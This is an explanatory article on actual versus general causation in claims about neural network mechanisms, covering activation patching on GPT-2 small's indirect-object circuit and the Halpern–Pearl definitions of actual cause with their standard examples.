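# Actual causation and general causation in claims about neural network mechanisms

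## Activation patching and the two kinds of causal claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes the value of one part while the network runs and measures what happens to the output. Researchers draw causal conclusions from these experiments, and the conclusions come in two kinds. Take GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues it with "Mary". One of the model's parts goes by the label "head 9.9", and a researcher might assert either of these sentences about it:

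- Head 9.9 caused the answer "Mary" on this prompt.
- Head 9.9 moves names to the output.

The first sentence is a claim of actual causation, also called token or singular causation, which relates particular events. The second is a claim of general causation, or type causation, which relates variables or kinds of events across many cases.

The claim that head 9.9 caused the answer on this prompt can be true while the claim that it moves names in general is false, and vice versa. Suppose the head only raised the score of "Mary" after the word "to", whatever names the text contained. It might well have caused the answer on this prompt, but it would not move names, because it would still raise the score of "Mary" on a sentence about Alice and Bob. Now suppose the head does move names across thousands of sentences, but on this prompt it picked up "John", and other parts of the network produced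 "Mary" in spite of it. Then the general claim is true and the particular one is false. Both cases are hypothetical, but the distinction matters because an experiment on one prompt bears most directly on the particular claim, while the labels that researchers give to components are almost always general claims.

### What is inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

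For each token position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each of the network's 12 layers adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its 12 attention heads. At a given position, a head divides a fixed total weight among that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), takes information from their residual streams in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A head therefore moves information between positions. Head 9.9 is head number 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The rest of what a layer adds comes from an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into the logits for the next token.

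### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. Some variables lie outside the model and have no equations. A setting of these outside variables is called a context, and it determines the values of all the other variables.

Neural networks fit this scheme unusually well. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph, with the components as the nodes between input and output. The prompt is the context, and the variables are the activations, the values that the components output on that prompt. The weights, which are fixed after training, supply the equations.

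A drastically reduced model of the Mary prompt might have three variables. Let *u* be the prompt, *I* the output of some earlier head that affects where head 9.9 attends, *N* the output of head 9.9, and *L* a score that says how strongly the network favours "Mary":

*I* = f(*u*)
*N* = g(*u*, *I*)
*L* = h(*u*, *I*, *N*)

Intervening on *N* means replacing the second equation with a constant, which the causal literature writes as do(*N* = *n*). *I* keeps its value because *N* does not occur in its equation, and *L* takes the value the third equation now gives. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component as the difference in some output measure between the normal run and a run with such an intervention.

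A researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one value altered, whereas an epidemiologist cannot rerun a patient's life without the cigarettes. The network's computation is deterministic once the weights and prompt are fixed, so counterfactuals are easy to compute. It is harder to say which of the many available counterfactuals bears on a given causal claim, and the answer depends in part on the choice of variables. The same network can be treated as a causal model over attention heads, single neurons, whole layers, or directions that a second algorithm has picked out of the activations. Below, "component" means any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, and most of the examples are heads.

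### Patching on one prompt pair

Activation patching is an intervention of this kind in which the constant comes from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why this is better than the older practice of setting an activation to zero. An activation carries many pieces of information at once, such as that the text is English or that a name should come next. Zeroing the activation removes all of them, whereas patching in the activation from a prompt that differs in a single respect changes one piece and leaves the others roughly as they were.

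For the Mary prompt the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a contrast prompt (the literature mostly writes "corrupted"). Here the clean prompt is the sentence above. The contrast prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".
2. Run the network on the clean prompt and store the output of head 9.9.
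3. Run it on the contrast prompt and store the output of head 9.9 there.
4. Run one of the two prompts again. When the computation reaches head 9.9, overwrite its output with the stored value from the other prompt, and let all later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the final logits with those of the run without the patch.

Step 4 can go in two directions. Noising puts the contrast activation into the clean run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts the clean activation into the contrast run, to see whether the behaviour comes back.

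The effect is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here logit("Mary") − logit("John"). It is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the contrast prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) make their contrast prompts by the same swap of the second name. They divide the change a denoising patch causes in the logit difference by the gap between the clean and contrast runs. A result of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value.

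In an invented example, the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the contrast prompt, a gap of 8. A denoising patch, which puts head 9.9's clean activation into the contrast run, raises the logit difference from −4 to −2, a quarter of the gap. A noising patch, which puts the same head's contrast activation into the clean run, lowers it from +4 to +3, an eighth of the gap. These results are consistent because the other heads are processing "Mary gave a drink to" in the first case and "John gave a drink to" in the second.

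Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the alternatives, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily shift the difference by a fixed amount. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends heavily on the starting point. They estimate that two extra logits can raise that probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The subtraction also cancels whatever raises both names alike, such as the output of parts of the network that detect that a name should come next. However, the difference increases equally whether the logit of "Mary" rises or the logit of "John" falls. In the example above, a denoising patch that merely broke the network and left both names with equal logits would move the difference from −4 to 0 and score one half, even though it carried no information about Mary. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

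The result also depends on the contrast prompt. Swapping the second name changes who gives the drink but keeps the same two people. If the contrast sentence has three different names instead (Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink), no name occurs twice, so patching also finds the components that detect the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result finds only activations involved in the difference between the two prompts. A head that processes something the two prompts share will show no effect, however much the answer depends on it.

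### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers usually read noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. On this reading, if putting the contrast activation into the clean run breaks the behaviour, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. If putting the clean activation into the contrast run brings the behaviour back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give this reading, and the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still describes the two directions in these terms.

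Neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The contrast prompts are random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because losing any one of them breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't help while "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron is enough because its stored value was computed from clean versions of everything before it. If the network instead had two parallel routes, each sufficient on its own, denoising would find both and noising either one would find neither, because the other would still produce the completion.

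Calling a component "sufficient" or "necessary" without qualification leaves out a condition. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to make these methods usable by non-experts, correctly describes a successful denoising patch as showing sufficiency "in the target context", that is, given everything else that happens in the contrast run. Similarly, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which needs a structural model to specify what stays fixed while the component changes. In a network, the structural model is already available, but the researcher must still choose what to hold fixed. Ordinary patching implicitly keeps everything upstream of the patch as it was and lets everything downstream respond.

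### The indirect-object circuit

The Mary prompt comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. In this task, an opening clause names two people, a later clause names one of them again as the giver, and the model has to name the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

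Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for the behaviour. Its 26 attention heads, grouped into seven classes, find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Heads in the early and middle layers detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. The classes that matter most for what follows act later, at the end of the prompt.

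| Class | Heads | Role on the Mary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" and lower the weight that the name movers put on "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of this in a normal run, and make up for the name movers when a researcher disables those |

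(The "S" stands for the subject, here John.) The backup heads came as a surprise when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Three results support the claim that head 9.9 is a name mover. Wang and colleagues used a variant of noising called path patching, in which the patched value reaches the logits directly and not through other heads, and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large positive effects. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. In a further test, separate from the task, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

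This is good evidence for "head 9.9 moves names to the output", at least for sentences of this type, but hardly any evidence for "head 9.9 caused the answer on this prompt", because every figure is an average over hundreds of prompts or more. Averages can also miss relevant heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time on 500 of these sentences, using the contrast prompt described above and measuring the logit difference, only one of the three name movers stood out.

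The circuit was never a complete account of GPT-2 small, which was already tiny beside the leading models of 2022. On its own, the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, and Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Researchers in 2026 still use it as a test case, partly because it is so well documented. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it as the reference circuit in a study of the model's mistakes. The model prefers the wrong name on 640 of the study's 60,000 prompts. Head 9.9 cannot have caused a correct answer on those 640, even if the general claim is sound, because the model did not give one.

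In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They found that in GPT-2 small the circuits fall into two groups, according to whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. Head 9.9 moves the name in both groups, but different signals steer it. Where the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. Where it comes first, as in the Mary prompt, the head depends on vaguer cues about parallel structure. The general claim about what the head does holds for both groups, but a general claim about how the network gets the head to attend to the correct name would have to be split in two.

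A patching result on one prompt pair measures one component in one context against one alternative value. Drawing a causal conclusion about that prompt requires knowing whether a changed output is enough to establish a cause, and whether an unchanged output is enough to rule one out. The backup heads already make the second doubtful, and the formal definition of actual cause was built with such cases in mind. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching does not show how the network behaves outside the prompts used. A general claim about the network therefore needs to specify a prompt population, meaning the set or distribution of prompts it is about, and what must hold across that population for the claim to be true.

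## Actual causation and the Halpern–Pearl definition

The usual starting point for defining actual causation is the but-for test, which says that *A* caused *B* if *B* would not have happened but for *A*. Courts use it, David Hume stated a version of it in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in *Causation* (1973). Applying the test means removing the candidate cause, letting everything else respond, and checking whether the effect still occurs.

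### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same instant. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. By the same reasoning, neither is his. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are active at once and each alone would have been enough.

Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This story, from the philosopher Ned Hall, is the standard example of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would otherwise have produced it. Nearly everyone thinks that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Under the but-for test, neither throw is a cause, because the bottle would still have broken if only Suzy or only Billy had thrown.

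Lewis handled some cases of preemption by counting *C* as a cause of *E* if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. Suppose Billy puts his rock down as soon as he sees Suzy throw. The shattering then depends on Suzy's rock being in the air, because Billy has already put his down, and her rock being in the air depends on her throw. But this approach fails when Billy's rock is already flying too. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, since Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered it a moment later, so the last step in the chain lacks the required dependence.

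In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall proposed that people use the word "cause" for two relations: dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and production, where the cause helps to bring the effect about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it.

### The three conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl thought a single definition could cover both. Their *Causes and Explanations* (2005) starts from the observation that an effect that doesn't depend on its cause outright may still depend on it once certain other variables are held fixed. It is hard to say which variables one may hold fixed, and at what values. Their definition has gone through three versions, and the most recent, in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), is the simplest.

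The definition applies to a structural causal model *M* in a context *u*. The notation (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [*X* ← *x*′]φ means that φ would be true if an intervention set *X* to *x*′, the operation written do(*X* = *x*′) above. *X* may be one variable or several. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ in (*M*, *u*) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ.
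- **AC2.** There is a set *W* of other variables, with actual values *w*, and an alternative setting *x*′ of *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬φ.
- **AC3.** No strict subset of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both actually happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that one may hold some other variables at their actual values while changing *X*. Those variables, their values and the alternative setting of *X* together form the witness. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

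If *W* is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, and Halpern proves that a but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. A variable is therefore a cause if changing it changes the outcome, but it may still be a cause if the outcome stays the same, because the outcome might change once the right variables are held fixed.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on what φ is. In an example Halpern and Pearl discuss, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May, so the rain is a cause of the fire's happening in June but not of there being a fire. They extend the definition to cover such contrasts by replacing ¬φ in AC2 with a particular alternative outcome. The cause can have a contrast too. "Susan's running rather than walking caused her fall" implies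 that she would not have fallen had she walked, but leaves open what would have happened had she skipped.

### Suzy's rock, line by line

The model needs five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: *ST* (Suzy throws), *BT* (Billy throws), *SH* (Suzy's rock hits the bottle), *BH* (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) and *BS* (the bottle shatters). The context makes both children throw, and the other equations are:

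*SH* = *ST*
*BH* = *BT* ∧ ¬*SH*
*BS* = *SH* ∨ *BH*

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The table gives the actual values and the results of three interventions.

| | Actual events | Suzy doesn't throw | Suzy doesn't throw, *BH* frozen at 0 | Billy doesn't throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ST* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *BT* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *SH* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *BH* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
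| *BS* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Take *ST* = 1 as the candidate cause of *BS* = 1.

1. Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds.
2. Try AC2 with nothing frozen. Setting *ST* to 0 makes *SH* 0, which lets Billy's rock hit, so *BH* becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters.
3. Try AC2 with *W* = {*BH*}. The actual value of *BH* is 0. With *ST* set to 0 and *BH* frozen at 0, neither rock hits and *BS* is 0. AC2 holds.
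4. The candidate is a single variable, so AC3 holds, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

Billy's throw also satisfies AC1, but it fails AC2, which would require the bottle to survive when *BT* is set to 0. The bottle survives only if *SH* = 0, and *SH* is 1 whether it is frozen or follows *ST*, which is also 1, so no choice of *W* helps. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either. Any larger set of variables that can be changed to save the bottle contains one that can save it without changing *BT*, so AC3 excludes the larger set.

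The witness is a strange scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still doesn't hit the bottle. Halpern defends it by noting that people argue that Suzy caused the bottle to shatter because her rock hit it and Billy's didn't. Holding *BH* at 0 keeps Billy's miss fixed while we test whether the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw.

Halpern and Pearl give a second model to address the suspicion that *SH* and *BH* build the answer into the first. The second model's variables record only whether something hits the bottle at each moment and whether it is already broken. The same two equations apply at every moment and don't mention whose rock it is, yet Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's is not. The model does need some variable whose value depends on which throw broke the bottle. A lawyer who wants to show that one gunman fired the fatal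 shot likewise needs evidence such as the side on which the bullet entered.

### Three versions of the second condition

The two earlier versions have the same AC1 and AC3 and a different AC2. Halpern and Pearl published the original version in a 2001 conference paper and the updated version in the 2005 article. Both versions divide the model's variables into a set *Z*, which contains *X*, and a set *W*, and they allow *W* to be set to any values *w*′, including values it did not have. Under both versions, Suzy's throw is a cause because the shattering depends on it when Billy doesn't throw.

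With that much freedom, however, Billy's throw would pass too, by setting Suzy's to 0. AC2 therefore has two parts in these versions. Writing *z*\* for the actual values of *Z*:

- **AC2(a), original and updated:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*′]¬φ.
- **AC2(b), original:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*′, *Z*′ ← *z*\*]φ for every subset *Z*′ of *Z*.
- **AC2(b), updated:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W*′ ← *w*′, *Z*′ ← *z*\*]φ for every subset *Z*′ of *Z* and every subset *W*′ of *W*.

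Part (b) is a sufficiency requirement. With the candidate cause in place, the effect must still occur in the altered setting, even if some variables in *Z* return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle does not shatter when *ST* is set to 0, *BT* stays at 1 and *BH* returns to its actual value of 0.

The 2005 change addressed a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and fires his own gun, so *D* = (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *C*. In the actual case, *A* loads the gun, *B* doesn't shoot, and *C* kills the prisoner. The original version counts *A*'s loading as a cause of death, because the death depends on it in the setting where *B* shoots and *C* does not. The updated version also requires that, with *A* loading, the prisoner still dies when only part of that change is made. If *C* doesn't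 shoot and *B* still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so *A*'s loading is not a cause.

Under the modified version, *W* may take only its actual values. Part (b) is then redundant, since keeping *X* at its actual value and freezing other variables at theirs changes nothing. Halpern and Pearl rejected this restriction in 2005, arguing that some genuine causes show up only in settings that did not occur. Halpern adopted it ten years later, although it changes how the definition treats overdetermination.

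### The forest fire

Lightning strikes a dry forest (*L* = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match (*MD* = 1), and the forest burns (*FF* = 1). In the conjunctive scenario the fire needs both, so *FF* = *L* ∧ *MD*. If either were absent, there would be no fire, so each is a but-for cause and hence a cause under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

In the disjunctive scenario, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, so *FF* = *L* ∨ *MD*. Under the updated definition, we can take *W* = {*MD*} and set *MD* to 0. The forest then burns if and only if lightning strikes, which satisfies AC2(a). If lightning strikes, the forest burns whether *MD* stays at 0 or returns to its actual value, which satisfies AC2(b). The lightning is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so is the match.

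Under the modified version, *MD* can't be held at 0 when testing *L* = 1, because the arsonist did drop the match. With *MD* at 1, frozen or not, the forest burns without the lightning, so *L* = 1 is not a cause. *MD* = 1 alone is not a cause for the same reason. If *X* is the pair, setting both variables to 0 prevents the fire with nothing frozen, and AC3 holds because neither conjunct passes alone. The cause is *L* = 1 ∧ *MD* = 1, and each conjunct is part of a cause.

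| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original and updated | Lightning is a cause; the match is a cause | Lightning is a cause; the match is a cause |
| Modified | Lightning is a cause; the match is a cause | The pair is the cause; each member is part of it |

The simultaneous rocks have the same structure as the disjunctive fire. Halpern sees merit in both treatments. People readily call the lightning a cause of the fire, but only the modified version separates a fire that needed both sources from one that needed either. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two, though the converse is false. For example, a lamp might light when at least two of three switches match, where each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1 and they are now at 1, −1 and −1. Under the original and updated versions, the switch at 1 is a cause of the light, because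 it would matter if another switch moved to 1. Under the modified version, it is not part of any cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the original definition, each of the winner's voters is a cause of the victory whether the vote is 11–0 or 6–5. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility that distinguishes these cases. The degree is 0 if *X* = *x* is not a cause of φ. Otherwise it is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed from their actual values before φ depends on *X*.

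In the 6–5 election every winning vote is already critical, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of a whole. The count must be restated for the modified definition, because its witnesses hold variables only at their actual values. Under that definition, the smallest cause of the 11–0 victory is any group of six voters, and dividing 1 by the size of the group again gives 1/6.

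Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0, since one change (Billy not throwing) makes the bottle depend on Suzy. Suzy's 1/2 depends on excluding the peculiar world in which Billy throws and misses. If that world is allowed, freezing *BH* at its actual value of 0 requires no change, so *k* is 0 and Suzy's degree is 1. Halpern notes in a later survey, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), that the result varies with which settings are allowable.

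An agent's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live rounds, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live rounds has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

### How hard it is to check a cause

Testing one witness takes only a single run of the model with some variables set, but finding a witness, or showing that none exists, can require trying very many sets *W*. In complexity theory, a problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-complete if it is also as hard as any problem in NP. The class Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher, because checking a proposed solution there can require searching through every possible counterexample.

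| Version | Is this single variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if all variables have two values | The same, because causes are always single variables |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the complexity results for the original version in 2002. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved those for the updated version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), and Halpern proved those for the modified version. Problems in the D classes combine a search with a proof that another search fails. Here, one must find a witness for a set of variables (AC2) and show that no smaller set has one (AC3). The modified version is easier because it lacks part (b) of AC2, which requires the effect to survive every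 partial change.

Halpern's proof that the single-variable case is hard shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which variables to freeze. Let *X*₀ be 0, let *X*₁ to *X*ₙ copy it, and let *Y* = *X*₀ ∧ ψ, where ψ is any logical formula in *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. Every variable is 0 at the start. Setting *X*₀ to 1 makes each copy 1 unless it is frozen at 0, so choosing which copies to freeze amounts to choosing a truth value for every variable in ψ. Finding a witness therefore means finding values that make ψ true, which is the satisfiability problem, a classic NP-complete problem.

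These are worst-case results, and small models are manageable. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified definition to networks whose inputs are yes-or-no features linked by a causal model, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses. The causes it computes are input features rather than components. Each feature can be a candidate cause, frozen, or free to respond, so 28 features allow 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The algorithm rules out whole regions of combinations at once, and at that size it found every minimal cause within 180 seconds per case. At 30 features it finished about two thirds of the cases.

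### Verdicts depend on the choice of variables

The most persistent objection is that redescribing a situation can change the verdict. Halpern's own variations on the disjunctive fire do this even though the forest burns in exactly the same circumstances as before. One variation adds three variables for how the fire started: by lightning alone (*L* ∧ ¬*MD*), by the match alone (¬*L* ∧ *MD*), or by both together. The forest burns if any of the three is 1. We can now freeze "lightning alone" and "match alone" at their actual value, 0. Removing the lightning then turns "both together" to 0, and there is no fire. The lightning, previously only part of a cause, is now a cause, and so is the match. Another variation adds only the variable "match alone", with *FF* = *L* ∨ (match alone). The lightning is then the sole cause, and the match is not even part of one.

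Halpern and Pearl call this relativity "a feature of our model, not a bug". They hold that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which model best represents the situation, and that their definition rightly directs the argument to the choice of model. Halpern adds that including a variable for the mechanism shows the modeller's interest in how the fire came about, and that the verdict should reflect this interest. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective to that extent, but deny that causation itself must be.

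The reply is fair, but it means that nobody can report an actual cause without saying which variables were in the model. It also gives only loose guidance about which variables to include.

Under the updated version, what counts as a cause can also depend on the range of values a variable could take. For example, company *A* dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company *B* dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If *A* could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, *B* is not a cause of the fish dying. If *A* could also have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, *B* is a cause, because at that amount the fish would have died with *B*'s 60 kilograms and survived without them. Under the modified version, only *A* is a cause, whatever other amounts *A* could have dumped.

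### Same equations, different intuitions

A second difficulty is that people can judge two cases differently even when the cases share the same equations. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in it, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and here both conditions hold. The equation has the same form as in the disjunctive fire example, and the corresponding variables have the same values. Most people would say that the lightning had a part in causing the fire, but few would say that the antidote had a part in the victim's survival. A definition that uses only equations and values cannot distinguish the two cases.

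Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed adding a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, where "normal" covers what is typical, what people expect, and what rules or morals require. A witness then counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. For the fire, the witness is a world without lightning or arson, which is at least as normal as what happened. For the coffee, the witness is a world in which the assassin poisons it and the bodyguard does nothing. That world is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote does not count as a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015) cites psychological research showing that such considerations influence people's causal judgements. It also ranks causes by how normal their best witnesses are, which is one way to explain why people blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen.

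Appealing to normality can stop Suzy's throw from being a cause, because its witness was the world in which Billy throws accurately and doesn't hit, and that world may be abnormal. Halpern says in *Actual Causality* (2016) that this world does not seem so abnormal after all. In their review of the book, Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour (2018) find this unconvincing and point out that Billy's reliable aim is what makes the story a case of preemption. They find that ranking causes by their witnesses fails for Suzy as well. They seem to be right, at least on this example, since the ranking has to treat Billy's miss as normal only because the verdict requires it.

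### Whether examples can settle the matter

Most of this debate proceeds by counterexample. Someone finds a story in which a definition conflicts with intuition, and someone else revises the definition. In *Actual Causation*, Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010) doubt that this method can lead to a correct account, though they don't deny that one might exist. The stories discussed so far are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and little psychological research has examined whether the proposed definitions describe how people judge causation.

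One of their examples has five people on a ranch voting on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first dissents, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The round-up wins because the first two vote for it and the other three against. The first vote is a but-for cause, since if the first person had voted against, the majority would have decided against the round-up. The second is not, because if the second person had voted against, the first would have been a lone dissenter and won anyway. Under the modified definition the first vote is therefore the only cause. Halpern's intuition is that both votes are causes, and he gets that result by adding variables for which of the three rules decided the outcome. This can be defended as better modelling, but it also illustrates the worry, because he changed the model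 to match an intuition he already had.

Rosenberg and Glymour give a harsher case. A gang leader shoots a victim, and his followers, who always do as he does, shoot at the same moment. Any one of the bullets would have been fatal. Under the modified definition, the leader's action is a cause, because nobody would have shot without it, but the followers' actions are not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. Chockler and Halpern would answer such cases by saying that moral responsibility involves intentions and alternatives that a causal model leaves out.

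The reviewers accept the same verdict when the example is a machine. If one stuck component forces a second into the wrong state, and either would spoil the output, the repair is to replace the first. They distinguish mechanical cases, where the parts and their dependencies are settled, from cases in law or daily life, where judgements about cause mix with judgements about blame. A trained network is a mechanical case, so objections based on moral intuition matter less for it than objections to the choice of variables.

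### Rival definitions

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, agrees that examples alone cannot decide between definitions, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. He starts instead from a principle that Pearl had invoked and later revisions neglected: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. He makes "sufficient" and "necessary" precise in different ways and obtains twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, which gives that definition a justification independent of examples like Suzy and Billy. But Beckers recommends another of the twelve, which he thinks handles the problem cases better.

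Some alternatives stay closer to the but-for test. Hitchcock's 2001 definition picks a single causal path from *X* to *Y*, freezes all variables off the path at their actual values, and applies the but-for test. It handles the Suzy example correctly but fails on a simple network. Suppose *A* switches on both *B* and *C*, and either is enough to switch on *D*. *D* would not occur without *A*, so *A* is a but-for cause. But whichever path is tested, the frozen variable on the other path keeps *D* on, so Hitchcock's definition does not count *A* as a cause. The modified definition avoids this problem because it does not require freezing any variables. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that something very near the simple but-for definition works if the model describes sequences of actions in a richer logical language.

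There is no sign of convergence on a single definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes an ongoing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and notes that some philosophers now argue for several notions of actual causation instead of one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and asks only that it be useful. The modified version has done well by that standard. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) adopts it as the simplest to state and the easiest to work with, and Strobel and colleagues chose it for its handling of preemption and its lower complexity.

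## Testing for actual causes on a single prompt

A network running on one prompt is a structural causal model in one context, so the Halpern–Pearl definition applies to it directly. A researcher only has to decide what each term in the definition refers to.

| In the definition | In one forward pass |
|---|---|
| Context *u* | The clean prompt |
| Candidate cause *X* = *x* | A component's activation on the clean prompt |
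| Alternative value *x*′ | The same component's activation on the contrast prompt |
| Effect φ | An event such as "the logit difference is above zero" |
| Set *W* at its actual values | Other components, held at their activations on the clean prompt |

Testing AC1 takes one ordinary run, to check that the model prefers "Mary". To test AC2, the researcher runs the same prompt again, overwrites the candidate with its contrast activation and every component in *W* with its value from the ordinary run, and lets the rest compute. If the logit difference is no longer above zero, AC2 holds. AC3 holds automatically for a single component, as long as its whole activation counts as one variable.

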